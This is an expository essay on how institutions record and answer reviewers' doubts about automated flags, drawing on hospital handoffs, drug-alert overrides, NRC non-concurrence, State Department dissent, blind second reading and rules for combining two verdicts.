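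Police handcuffed Ibrahim at San Francisco airport in January 2005 and held her for about two hours. Officials soon took her off the no-fly list, but she stayed in the central database of suspected terrorists. Later that month the State Department revoked her visa. An official handling a stack of such cases, including hers, had written that they contained "virtually no derogatory information". The official had no time to ask each FBI agent why there was an investigation, so the department treated the investigation itself as enough reason to revoke a visa.

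The government conceded at trial that Ibrahim was not a threat to national security. Kelley learned of his mistake only in September 2013, when lawyers questioned him under oath.

The form was unusual, and an expert witness for Ibrahim, writing in Just Security, called its instruction odd. But a reservation form can easily cause the same error. If a list of checks has the heading "What I did not check", some reviewers will tick the checks they did, because most checklists work that way. The sample form avoids this by putting "checked" or "not checked" next to each item.

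Kelley also never saw a plain statement of what the boxes he ticked would do. A confirmation screen that read "You are asking airlines to refuse to carry Rahinah Ibrahim. Is this correct?" would probably have stopped him. If he had written a sentence explaining why he was interested in her, the visa officials could have weighed his reason and not just the existence of a file.

### Having the receiver repeat the message

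Many hospitals use a spoken version of that confirmation screen called I-PASS, a routine for doctors handing over patients at the end of a shift. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness (including plans for what might go wrong) and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions, so the outgoing doctor can tell whether the incoming doctor understood a warning.

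The severity categories include "watcher", used when a clinician has a gut feeling that a patient may get worse. The label lets a doctor pass on a worry in one word without having to prove it.

A 2014 study by Amy Starmer and colleagues compared 10,740 admissions before and after nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada adopted I-PASS. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%. Handoffs took no longer than before, at about two and a half minutes per patient. The study had no control group, and the hospitals also introduced training, observation and feedback, so it can't show how much the categories or the repetition contributed.

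Later studies have found improvements in handoffs more consistently than improvements in patients' health. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) analysed 705 electronic handoffs. Eight of the nine targeted elements had improved after 18 months, but there was no significant change in readmissions or in several complications. A randomised trial of a similar routine in intensive care, published in 2018, found that clinicians were less often unprepared for their shift, but it found no clear effect on how long patients stayed. Most poor handoffs do no harm, so it takes a very large study to detect an effect on patients.

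People also stop following the routine, which *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* describes as the most evident limitation of I-PASS. It cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. Required fields can therefore help people who already want to pass on good information, but it is harder to get good information from doctors who just want to finish an order.

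### What people write when they must give a reason

Hospital software warns doctors about possible problems, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and a doctor who overrides a warning often has to enter a reason. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reports that clinicians override these alerts frequently, so there are many entries to study.

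In 2007 Amy Grizzle and colleagues examined 291,890 alert overrides at US veterans' hospitals. The software required a reason for overriding the most serious alerts, yet 53% of the responses to them fell into the category "no reason provided". The researchers rated only 20% of the reasons as useful to the pharmacist who had to check the order. Software can't easily detect when someone fills a required field with a meaningless entry, such as a full stop.

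Menus prevent blank answers but encourage stock ones. Adam Wright and colleagues (2019) collected 177 different override reasons from ten US sites. One site's menu had three options and another's had 100, including some that had nothing to do with drug interactions. Three kinds of answer made up 78% of all overrides: the doctor would monitor the patient, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. These may often be true, but a pharmacist learns nothing from them about the particular patient. In some answers, the doctor promised a later step, such as a blood test, and then had to remember to order it. In others, the doctor left the matter to a colleague, who often couldn't see the entry.

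Wright and colleagues recommended better menus, alerts tailored to the patient, and buttons that carry out the promised step immediately. In a review chain, a reviewer who writes "needs the door camera footage" could request the footage from the same screen.

Fewer prompts may also help. In four months of 2020, clinicians at a hospital in Jeddah overrode 11,350 alerts that required a comment, about 93 a day. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* found that clinicians were most likely to respond appropriately to allergy alerts, which made up 2% of the total. People may take more care over rare prompts, although allergies may also be easier to judge.

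The best evidence that requiring a reason can change behaviour is a randomised trial of antibiotic prescribing in 47 US practices, which Daniella Meeker and colleagues published in 2016. In some practices, doctors who prescribed antibiotics for infections that rarely need them had to type a justification, which colleagues could then read in the patient's record. If they typed nothing, the record showed that they had given no justification. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23% to 5% in these practices, compared with a fall from 24% to 13% in practices that used none of the measures being tested. Much of the difference disappeared in the year after the prompts stopped.

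The trial measured prescriptions, not the quality of the justifications. Doctors could avoid the justification box by not prescribing, which was a good outcome for antibiotics. In a review chain this would be a problem, because a reviewer could avoid the box by choosing whichever verdict doesn't require it. IPIC reportedly has this flaw, since officials must explain rejections but not acceptances. A reservation field should therefore appear for both verdicts and take the same effort for each.

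An institution can test its own stock phrases by comparing how often they appear on flags that proved right and flags that proved wrong. Suppose "image quality limited" appears on 60% of the confirmed flags that were right and 66% of those that were wrong. The phrase's presence lowers the probability that a confirmed flag is right only from 31% to 29%, so it is nearly as uninformative as a standard disclaimer.

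### Hedging, delay and lawsuits

A reviewer who expects blame for a wrong confirmation may add a reservation to a case they don't doubt. Suppose reviewers in the example write reservations on all 173 weak cases and on half of the 61 strong ones. An institution that acts only on flags confirmed without reservations will then act on about 31 flags instead of 61, and will set aside about 22 correct flags for which a reviewer had found strong evidence.

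If reviewers give probabilities, the institution can discourage this by scoring them. The Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the flag was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who believes that a flag has a 74% chance of being right, and writes 74%, expects a score of

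$$0.74 \times (1-0.74)^2 + 0.26 \times (0-0.74)^2 \approx 0.19$$

A reviewer who writes "50%" to be safe scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a reviewer who gives honest probabilities does better over many cases. But the institution can score reviewers only on flags whose outcome it learns, and it seldom learns what happened in the cases it closed. To find out, it would need to reinvestigate a random sample of them.

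Delay is easier to control. Two minutes of writing on each of the 900 flags would take 30 hours. If reviewers gave every case a one-click grade and had to write a sentence only for weak cases, the writing would take about six hours. They could still add a sentence to any other case. When someone may be in immediate danger, the reviewer can call the decision-maker first and fill in the form afterwards.

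Fear of lawsuits is harder to answer because it is partly justified. Grossman and colleagues note that platform employees who report abuse material may have to give evidence in court, sometimes for years. One Yahoo executive's emails with law enforcement were disclosed in 2018, and he testified at two hearings in 2019 and at the trial in 2021. An employee who has seen this happen to a colleague may prefer to write as little as possible. Lawyers may advise the same, since an unanswered reservation in the files can be the best evidence against the institution.

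Leaving a doubt unrecorded offers less legal protection than it seems to. Since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), US prosecutors have had to give the defence important evidence in its favour. Later rulings extended this duty to evidence known only to the police, and it applies whether or not anyone wrote the evidence down. An examiner who leaves a doubt about an earlobe off the form makes it harder for the prosecutor to comply. In civil cases, a recorded reservation with a reasoned answer beside it can help the institution show that it took care.

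Training examiners to record observations rather than legal conclusions can reduce the remaining risk. An examiner can defend "the lobe seems to hang free" under questioning, but most aren't qualified to say "this arrest would be unlawful." A 2005 US law also keeps many confidential reports about patient safety out of lawsuits, so that hospital staff will report mistakes more freely. Similar secrecy would be wrong for a face match, because the person under arrest has the most to gain from reading the examiner's reservation.

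## Dissent that stays attached to the file

Even with better wording, a reservation field lets the next person approve a match without replying to an examiner who wrote that the earlobe looks wrong. A recorded dissent is harder to ignore because the reviewer signs a disagreement with the decision itself, and that disagreement stays with the file as it moves up the chain. Under stricter rules, someone must also answer the dissent before anyone acts on the decision.

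The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, has an unusually detailed system of this kind. Each letter, safety evaluation or policy paper its staff draft goes to a list of people who must "concur", or agree, before a manager signs it. Since 2006, an agency-wide procedure has let employees file a formal non-concurrence when they disagree with a draft. Software doesn't flag these drafts, but they pass through several reviewers, as flagged cases do.

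### How a non-concurrence moves with a document

In Management Directive 10.158, NRC (2020) sets out the steps:

1. The employee discusses the problem informally, usually with a supervisor. The employee must have a part in the document, as its author, a contributor, a reviewer or someone on the concurrence list. Contractors can't file, and other staff need a manager's permission.
2. If talking doesn't help, the employee fills in Section A of Form 757 with the reasons for disagreeing, the possible effect on the agency's mission and a proposed alternative. The employee also ticks whether they want a written reply and whether managers should consider publishing the form.
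3. A program manager in the Office of Enforcement checks that the employee is eligible and may arrange a meeting with the decision-maker to settle the matter quickly.
4. The employee's immediate supervisor reads the objection and signs Section B, with comments if the employee wants a written reply. A supervisor who agrees can join the dissent.
5. A coordinator summarises the issues, and the employee corrects the summary until both accept it. The coordinator then writes an evaluation in Section C that an independent reader could follow. If the agency changes nothing, the coordinator should record why.
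6. The whole package goes back to everyone on the concurrence list. People who have already agreed to the document can withdraw their agreement.
7. A senior executive, normally the one above the manager who will sign the document, signs Section C. The manager then signs the document.

The agreed summary serves the same purpose as the receiver's repetition in I-PASS. It lets the employee check that the coordinator has understood the objection before anyone rejects it.

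Under NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process Cover Page* (2019), the manager who would sign the disputed document normally approved the response to the objection, so managers were judging objections to their own decisions. The 2020 directive moved approval up one level, to an executive who is still in the same chain of command and may already have discussed the draft before anyone filed an objection.

The process has no fixed time limit. It follows the document's own deadline, although managers should extend that deadline if necessary and may not blame the employee for the delay. In the rare cases when a manager must sign before the process ends, the manager has to coordinate with the director of the Office of Enforcement. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, had recommended this check because managers previously needed only a "compelling reason"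 to sign early.

An office director who sends a document to the agency's most senior staff official must enclose the form, and so must that official when sending the document to the commissioners. The document itself need not mention the dissent. In NRC (2016), a policy paper on foreign ownership of reactors, staff did mention one, telling the commissioners that colleagues in two offices objected to how little the paper covered national security reviews. A commissioner could therefore learn of the dispute without opening the enclosures.

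An enclosed dissent can be longer than the document it comes with. NRC (2014) released a four-page letter about a planned reactor together with two non-concurrence forms, one of them eight pages long.

An employee who disagrees can also ask to be removed from the concurrence list without filing a form. The agency then deletes the employee's name from the official copy, so later readers see only the names of people who agreed. The employee's supervisor must tell the signer about the disagreement before the document goes out, but no record of it is attached to the document. If an employee files a form and is later persuaded to agree, the agency keeps the form, but the document doesn't show the earlier disagreement.

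Another gap is that an executive can decline to reply in writing. The executive must still sign the form to confirm that they considered the objection, but need not say why they rejected it.

### The dispute over a letter to GE-Hitachi

The NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process Cover Page* (2025) documents a complete case of staff dissent. In September 2024, the reactor manufacturer GE-Hitachi asked the NRC how to interpret a safety regulation for its small reactor, the BWRX-300. Managers in the licensing division told technical staff to draft a reply that gave applicants more flexibility than some of the staff thought the regulation allowed.

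Two senior engineers, Santosh Bhatt and Ryan Nolan, and a branch chief, Rebecca Patton, refused to concur. A fourth employee, John Lehning, was not on the concurrence list but helped write the objection. They argued that the letter contradicted about 50 years of practice and that the precedents GE-Hitachi cited did not support it. They believed the agency could change the meaning of a regulation only through formal rulemaking, with public notice. They also proposed alternatives, such as letting applicants request an exemption.

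The supervisors' section added little. One supervisor wrote that he had no responsibility for the document but supported the employee's participation. Another wrote only that he had read and understood the objection. The third, Patton herself, agreed with the objection.

Greg Bowman approved the agency's reply on 14 July 2025, 89 days after the date on the form. A technical expert from the research office had helped him assess the objection, and the agency's lawyers had reviewed the letter. He decided the letter needed no change, and the cover page records that the three employees "continued to non-concur".

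This dissent was overruled but not lost, because Bowman listed the staff's objections and answered each one. On the precedents, he replied that companies can have reasons for meeting a stricter standard than the law requires, so past practice doesn't settle what the regulation requires. The engineers considered that practice essential to understanding the regulation. A later reader can see that the two sides disagreed about how to read the regulation, and that the dispute wasn't just a misunderstanding.

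Some of Bowman's answers were less complete. The engineers wanted the agency to assess the effect on existing reactors before it sent the letter. He replied that the NRC would consider future licensing actions on their own merits, but he did not provide the assessment.

An outsider can't easily judge who was right, because the NRC removed much of the technical content before publishing the form. But the people who had to act on the letter could read the full version.

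The engineers also quoted management's written decision on an earlier disagreement, which they thought supported their position. Bowman replied that the decision had depended on the circumstances of that case. Written answers give staff something to cite in later disputes. Managers who know that staff will quote them may also write narrower answers.

### Challenging a decision already made

Non-concurrence applies only to drafts. Once the NRC has adopted a position, an employee can challenge it by filing a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO). According to Harrison, a three-person panel reviewed each DPO, and the employee could appeal to the agency's most senior staff official. Employees who lose a non-concurrence can raise the same objection as a DPO after the document comes out.

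A review chain needs both kinds of objection. An examiner who doubts a face match should be able to object before an arrest. An analyst who finds that a colleague closed a bank alert too soon can only ask someone to reopen it, because the decision has already been made. The DPO also suits complaints about a rule. If reviewers think a threshold excludes dangerous cases, objecting case by case is slow and may never reach anyone who can change it.

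The slowness of DPOs has been a recurring complaint. Harrison recommended letting managers answer a DPO without a panel if it repeated an old issue and contained no new information. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, asked the NRC to handle DPOs faster and to create ways to resolve them without escalation. The pressure has grown since May 2025, when President Trump ordered the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. An 89-day dispute would use up about a sixth of that time if work had to stop.

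### What happened to employees who filed

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (2010) called the process a valuable tool but found that many of the people involved did not understand it. The auditors interviewed 43 of them: 17 who had filed non-concurrences, 14 who were responsible for the documents, and 12 who had signed them. Thirty did not understand their own rights or duties. Some signers did not know that signing the form certified that the agency had adequately addressed the concern.

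Filers and signers also disagreed about what the process was for. Some filers thought it succeeded if managers considered their view, while some signers thought it succeeded as long as the employee had raised an objection. A signer who thinks raising the objection is enough can put the form on file, feel the process worked, and never think about the objection itself.

The auditors had trouble even finding the forms. They found seven by searching for the label that staff were supposed to attach. Other searches and interviews raised the total to 20 over three years, and the auditors thought there might be more. A dissent that stays attached to one document can still be missed by anyone trying to compare dissents, for instance to see whether several people have raised the same problem.

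Fifteen of the 17 filers were in grade GG-14 or above, near or beyond the top of the ordinary pay scale. The NRC employs many senior specialists, so this doesn't prove that junior staff were afraid to file. But first reviewers of automated flags are often junior, and a procedure that works for senior engineers may not work for them.

Some filers told the auditors that they had received worse performance ratings because they filed. The auditors checked the available appraisals and found three people whose scores had fallen in the next rating period, but nothing in the appraisals linked the lower scores to the filing. However, a manager who wanted to punish someone would be unlikely to say so in an appraisal. The number is also hard to interpret without a comparison group. If one employee in six gets a lower score for ordinary reasons, we would expect about three among 17 filers.

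A later NRC survey appeared to show a much larger problem. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent*, only 32% of participants said the agency had fully considered their views before making a decision. The article also reports that 75% said they received poor reviews after objecting, 63% felt excluded from work activities, 25% thought managers had passed them over for promotion and 25% reported verbal abuse.

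The article doesn't give the number of respondents, but the smallest group that could produce 75%, 63% and 25% is eight people (six, five and two of them). The 32% can't come from a group of eight, so it may be a percentage of a different group. The NRC may have first asked everyone whether they had suffered negative consequences, then asked only those who said yes what the consequences were. In that case, the article's claim that three-quarters of participants reported poor reviews would be wrong, although several people would still have reported serious harm.

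The article adds that the Inspector General was able to "substantiate" several claims that poor reviews followed objections. The auditors had confirmed only that three scores fell, and the article omits their caveat about the lack of a link between the objections and the lower scores.

In a more favourable summary from June 2014, which Kearney (2014) reposted, the NRC said that most employees knew about the process and would be willing to use it, but acknowledged that some users felt they had faced negative consequences. A spokesman told Government Executive that a division chief who had objected to a staff paper still had his job. He was a manager, though, so his experience is weak evidence of the risk to a junior engineer.

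The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, describes a harsher culture. Its *NRC and Safety Culture* quotes an NRC focus group participant as saying that "the unwritten policy … is you will not — not concur." *The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2014*, also from the group, alleges that the agency harassed and investigated an inspector who had filed several non-concurrences about earthquake risks at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. One quotation and one disputed case can't show how common such treatment was.

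Fear can suppress dissent even if reprisals are rare. In the earlier example of a reviewer deciding whether to override the software, an effort worth 4 raised the required probability that the flag was wrong from 50% to 70%. If the reviewer also expects damage to their career worth 5, the threshold rises to

$$\frac{10 + 4 + 5}{10 + 10} = 95\%$$

A reviewer who is 90% sure that the flag is wrong would then say nothing.

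The NRC has tried to reduce this fear. It gave awards to some employees who had filed, and its directive bans reprisals and makes them grounds for discipline. After a 2018 internal study of reprisals, the agency decided to act on seven of nine recommendations, according to NRC's *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*. It planned training, an awareness campaign and a neutral fact-finding process for allegations of retaliation, but was still considering options for that process when it reported in 2019. The 2020 directive refers employees who allege retaliation to managers, the Inspector General, grievance procedures and an outside federal office, but does not list a separate fact-finding process.

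### Whether more dissents are a good sign

How often people use a dissent procedure is an unreliable measure of how well it works because, as Harrison argued, the number of filings can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Filings may fall because managers have started to resolve disagreements early or because employees have given up, and they may rise because people trust the process more or because the agency is making worse decisions.

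His review, which collected more than 400 concerns about the NRC's two procedures, also found that employees who filed were mostly worried about effectiveness, such as whether case reviews were objective, while the managers who decided their cases were mostly worried about how long the process took. A reform that satisfied only the managers could speed up the process by making objections easier to dismiss.

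Harrison's interviewees broadly agreed that the NRC would in theory keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal way to disagree and get an answer. That is a reasonable way to treat employees, but for people affected by a decision, a process that never changes anything is hardly better than no process. It may even be worse if it leads angry employees to file a form instead of going to a regulator or a journalist.

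One way to look for this problem is to count how many dissents changed something. Suppose that one formal dissent in ten deserves to change the decision. If the managers always recognised those dissents, the chance that 30 in a row would change nothing is

$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$$

or about 4%. Thirty rejections in a row would therefore be suspicious. But informal discussions may settle most of the well-founded objections before anyone files, which would make a low success rate among formal dissents less worrying. An institution has to count the drafts that changed after informal objections too, and those are much harder to trace.

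After the 2010 audit, the NRC made the missing records easier to find and review. According to a status report on the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process*, the agency finalised its interim directive in March 2014 and added a requirement to assess the process periodically. Harrison later recommended tracking which filings had made a positive difference.

### Who receives the dissent and who must reply

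Other institutions send dissents to different people, and some don't require anyone to answer them.

| Procedure | Who receives the dissent | Who must reply | Where it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC non-concurrence | Everyone on the document's concurrence list | The approving executive, in writing if the employee asks | With the document |
| NASA formal dissent | The next level of management, with notice to the level above | The managers at that level | In the project's records |
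| State Department Dissent Channel | The policy planning staff, who pass it to senior officials | The policy planning staff | In a restricted file |
| Meta Oversight Board minority view | Everyone who reads the decision | Nobody | In the published decision |

NASA distinguishes between staff who disagree but will support a decision and staff who want a higher authority to reconsider it. In a formal dissent, the two sides jointly write a document that sets out the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The dissenter can appeal as far as the NASA administrator. Writing the document jointly makes it harder for one side to misrepresent the other, but the dissenter has to negotiate with people who may be more powerful.

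This procedure did not prevent bitter arguments about Starliner, the Boeing spacecraft that took two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024. After its thrusters malfunctioned, NASA and Boeing disagreed about whether it could safely bring the crew home, and NASA sent it back empty in September. When NASA published an investigation in February 2026, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that failures of leadership and decision-making were more troubling than the hardware failures, and that disagreements about the crew's return had deteriorated into unprofessional conduct. Although the cautious side won, the case suggests that a right of appeal is not enough to make people comfortable disagreeing in the meetings before an appeal.

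The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for employees who disagree with foreign policy. Employees send their messages to the policy planning staff, who advise the secretary of state, bypassing any ambassador or immediate superior who might want to stop them. The staff must normally give a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. But the message isn't attached to the policy papers it criticises, so an official who later reads those papers may not know it exists.

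In July 2021, about two dozen employees at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said he had read the message and replied. He later resisted giving it to Congress, arguing that staff would stop using the channel if they expected their messages to become public. In 2023 the department let members of a House committee read it with the names removed, which protected the employees and allowed outsiders to check what they had written.

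Large numbers of signatures haven't guaranteed success. About 1,000 diplomats signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban in January 2017. His press secretary replied that they should "either get with the program or they can go". In early 2025, Reuters reported that more than 700 people had signed a letter, intended for the channel, opposing the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development. The government closed the agency that July.

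The Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, includes dissenting views in its published decisions. It attributes them to "a minority" without naming the members. For example, in May 2021 the Board upheld Facebook's decision to suspend Donald Trump but criticised the suspension for having no time limit. A minority wanted Facebook to require suspended users to recognise their wrongdoing before they could return. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on the content in question and respond to its recommendations, but it doesn't have to respond to the minority.

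Anyone who opens the ruling can find a minority view included in it, but a view in a separate enclosure is easier to overlook. A summary of the ruling can still leave out the minority view, as the public version of the Iraq estimate left out dissents.

### Making the person who overrules explain

All these procedures depend on the dissenter doing something unusual. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts some of the burden on the person with more power. According to Harrison, who drew on an earlier study of the agency's drug centre, an FDA decision-maker who overrules a recommendation must write a memo explaining why.

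Outsiders can learn a lot from such a memo, as the FDA's approval of the gene therapy Elevidys shows. In June 2024 Peter Marks, who ran the centre for vaccines and gene therapies, expanded the drug's approval to more patients with a muscle-wasting disease. FDA reviewers had opposed this because the main trial had missed its primary goal. Marks wrote that he found the secondary results persuasive, and the FDA published both his memo and the reviewers' assessments. In 2025 two boys died of liver failure after treatment, but their deaths don't settle the dispute because it was mainly about whether the drug worked.

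This rule helps reviewers who fear reprisals, because they make recommendations as part of the job and don't have to decide whether to start a formal dispute. Whoever rejects a recommendation does the extra work.

A duty to explain could also discourage good decisions, because a busy decision-maker may follow a weak recommendation if overruling it takes longer. In the example of the 234 confirmed flags, 162 are wrong, so a decision-maker who approved them all to avoid writing memos would do a great deal of harm. As with the reservation field, one remedy is to ask for a short reason whichever way the decision goes. The reason also needs to be specific to the case, since "considered and rejected" gives no more information than a signature.

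### Why anonymity often fails

Harrison concluded that letting people dissent anonymously, to protect them from reprisals, would not work for non-concurrence. Only people who wrote, contributed to or reviewed a document may file a non-concurrence on it, so there may be only a handful of people who could have filed. According to Harrison, NASA does let employees submit differing views anonymously, and the NRC allows it for DPOs.

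Suppose three people reviewed a face match and one of them files an anonymous objection. A manager guessing at random has a one in three chance of naming the author. Each of the other two reviewers can rule themselves out, so they have a one in two chance. A detail in the objection, such as a remark about earlobes, may also identify the author by showing who studied the image most closely.

Harrison noted that an employee who loses a non-concurrence could still file an anonymous DPO. But anyone who read the first objection will probably recognise the arguments. Anonymity also means that a coordinator can't ask the author what the objection means, or check with the author that a summary of it is fair.

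The Oversight Board can hide its dissenters more easily than a typical review chain can, because it has many more members and doesn't reveal which of them sat on the panel for a case. An institution could use similar anonymity for complaints about a rule. If 60 analysts use the same threshold, one of them can criticise it without being easy to identify. For an objection to a particular case, hiding the name from only some readers may be more realistic. The person who answers the dissent would know who wrote it, while the reviewer's performance assessor and later readers would see only a role, such as "second examiner". This won't protect a reviewer if a hostile superior answers the dissent, so someone other than the reviewer's superior should answer it.

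### A shorter version for thousands of flags

The NRC process would be far too slow for most automated flags. The average number of open disputes, *L*, equals the number that arrive each day, *λ*, multiplied by the number of days each one lasts, *W*:

$$L = \lambda W$$

If an office handles 2,000 flags a day and reviewers dissent on 1% of them, it gets 20 dissents a day. If each took 89 days, as the dispute over the GE-Hitachi letter did, about 1,780 would be open at any time. Many of the people concerned would be waiting for a payment or a medical appointment.

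A shorter version could drop the supervisor's comments, the agreed summary and the recirculation to everyone who had already signed. It should still keep the reviewer's reason in their own words and require, before any serious action, a reply from someone who did not write the disputed verdict. The next person should receive the dissent and the reply, with a notice at the top of the file that a dissent exists.

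For a face match, the second examiner might write that the earlobe hangs free in the still but not in the mugshot. A commanding officer who wants to proceed would have to answer that point, perhaps by writing that the door camera shows an attached earlobe. It would not be enough to write that other evidence supports the match. If the commander can't answer the point, the investigator should check the footage before anyone requests a warrant.

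Twenty replies at five minutes each would take less than two hours a day. If reviewers dissented on 5% of flags instead, the replies would take more than eight hours, so the office would need another person or a stricter rule about which cases require a reply. It could reserve written replies for actions that are hard to reverse, such as an arrest, and give a quick second look to those that are easier to reverse, such as a delayed payment.

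An exception is needed for emergencies, so that if someone may be about to commit violence, the decision-maker can act at once and answer the dissent the next day. A second manager should know about each exception, as in the NRC's rule on early signing, because otherwise every case with a deadline may be treated as an emergency. The same exception should be available to a reviewer who objects to closing a case. The file should stay open and the evidence should be kept until somebody answers the objection, because a reply the next day is of little use if the institution has already deleted the footage.

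## Independent second judgements and rules for disagreement

Reservation fields and dissents help only if a reviewer has a doubt and is willing to write it down. An institution can also have a second person judge the same case without knowing what the first one concluded. If their verdicts differ, the doubt becomes visible without anyone having to object to a colleague's decision.

### Judging before seeing the first verdict

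In blind review, the second reviewer examines the evidence and records a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's. The main argument for it is that people tend towards conclusions they already know. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found 29 studies showing this kind of influence across 14 forensic disciplines.

In routine breast screening in England, two readers judge each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. The computer system can hide the first reader's opinion from the second by showing only "Entered". Practice varies between centres. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that British second readers can unblind themselves and that European guidelines make no recommendation on blinding.

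*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared about 382,000 women whose second reader was blinded to the first reader's opinion with about 737,000 whose second reader could see it. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader had recalled her, a blinded second reader agreed 69.8% of the time and an unblinded one 74.7%. Seeing the first opinion therefore removed about five disagreements per 100 recalls, out of about 30. If the first reader had not recalled the woman, the second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time in both groups. Unblinded second readers therefore seem to have copied some recalls but not dismissals.

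Blinding also hides the first examiner's reservations. A second examiner who doesn't know that a colleague had doubts about the ears may not look closely at them. To solve this, the second examiner can record a verdict and a grade before opening the first examiner's form, then answer any reservation in a dated addition. This gives the institution both an independent verdict and a check on the specific doubt.

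Blinding doesn't help when the same dark image misleads both reviewers, or when each looks less carefully because someone else is checking.

### Revealing the evidence in stages

A similar procedure protects a single reviewer's judgement from other information in the case. Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed linear sequential unmasking in 2015 for forensic examiners who compare a trace from a crime scene with a sample from a suspect. In the example of the shop video, it could work like this:

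1. The examiner sees only the still from the video and describes the man's features, including what the shadows hide.
2. The examiner submits the description, with a confidence grade for each feature, and the system locks it.
3. The system reveals the mugshot, and the examiner compares the two faces.
4. The examiner may revise the description within set limits and must record each change.
5. The examiner receives any other facts the comparison requires, such as the age of the mugshot. A witness's identification stays hidden because it has no bearing on whether the faces look alike.

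*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* says the core of the method is to examine the trace alone first and then restrict later changes. The restriction is meant to prevent the kind of backwards reasoning that misled examiners in the Mayfield case. Dror says the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly in response to that case.

In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the method to work that involves no comparison. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. A forensic pathologist, for example, should examine the body first. Similarly, a bank analyst could read the transactions before seeing the alert's risk score or a colleague's notes.

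These criteria can conflict. A customer's earlier fraud conviction may be both relevant and highly biasing, so somebody has to decide when the analyst learns of it. Limits on changes can also preserve mistakes, because a clear mugshot may help the examiner notice a real feature they overlooked in the still. If the examiner records the change, a later reader can at least see that the examiner noted the feature only after seeing the mugshot.

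The procedure has practical problems too. Software can hide a mugshot from the examiner, but it can't stop an investigator from phoning to say that the suspect has confessed. A large laboratory can appoint someone to take such calls and release information in sequence, but a small unit may have only one examiner. The procedure also doesn't change the fact that the software chose the mugshot because it resembled the still. The evidence for the procedure comes mainly from experiments showing that context sways examiners, and there is much less evidence on how accurate examiners become when they follow all the steps.

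### Combining two verdicts

An institution with two independent verdicts needs a rule for acting on them. In the running example, each reviewer confirms 80% of the 90 right flags and 20% of the 810 wrong ones. If they work independently, the probability that both confirm a right flag is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%.

| Rule for acting | Right flags acted on | Wrong flags acted on | Share of actions that are right |
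|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer confirms | 72 (80%) | 162 (20%) | 31% |
| Both must confirm | 58 (64%) | 32 (4%) | 64% |
| Either may confirm | 86 (96%) | 292 (36%) | 23% |
| A third reviewer settles splits | 81 (90%) | 84 (10%) | 49% |

Sah and Stiglitz showed the general pattern in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which compares organisations that choose between good and bad projects. If one reviewer accepts a project with probability *p*, the probabilities under the two rules are

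$$P(\text{both accept}) = p^2, \qquad P(\text{at least one accepts}) = 1-(1-p)^2$$

For any *p* between 0 and 1, the first number is smaller than *p* and the second is larger. Requiring both therefore stops more projects, good and bad, and accepting either lets more of them through. The better rule depends on how common good projects are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

In the example, the two rules differ only in how they treat the 288 flags on which the reviewers disagree. About 29 of these flags are right and 259 are wrong. Acting on them makes sense only if the benefit of acting on a right flag is more than nine times the harm of acting on a wrong one. That might be true of a discreet phone call to a customer, but it is almost certainly not true of an arrest.

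The rule also determines which doubts can affect the outcome. If both reviewers must confirm a flag, one who doubts it can stop the case alone by rejecting the flag, but one who thinks a colleague was wrong to reject it cannot keep the case open. If either may confirm, a reviewer can advance a case alone but cannot stop one that a colleague has confirmed. An institution that worries about losing both kinds of doubt needs some way to review cases where the reviewers disagree.

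The table assumes that reviewers don't adjust their standards to the rule. A reviewer who knows that a colleague must also confirm may be more willing to write "confirmed", which would reduce the protection against wrong actions.

### What an arbitrator needs to know

Arbitration is a further judgement made when two reviewers disagree. Suppose the arbitrator receives one "confirmed" and one "rejected". The confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the rejection a ratio of 1/4, so they cancel out:

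$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{9}$$

After two reviews, the flag still has a 10% chance of being right, exactly what it had before anyone looked at it.

Now suppose the first form also states that the confirmation rested on strong evidence, which has a likelihood ratio of 25. The odds become

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 25 \times \frac{1}{4} \approx 0.69$$

which means a probability of 41%. If the evidence was weak, the probability is only 4%. The 288 split cases therefore contain about 44 that deserve serious attention and 244 that mostly don't, but the arbitrator can't tell them apart from the votes.

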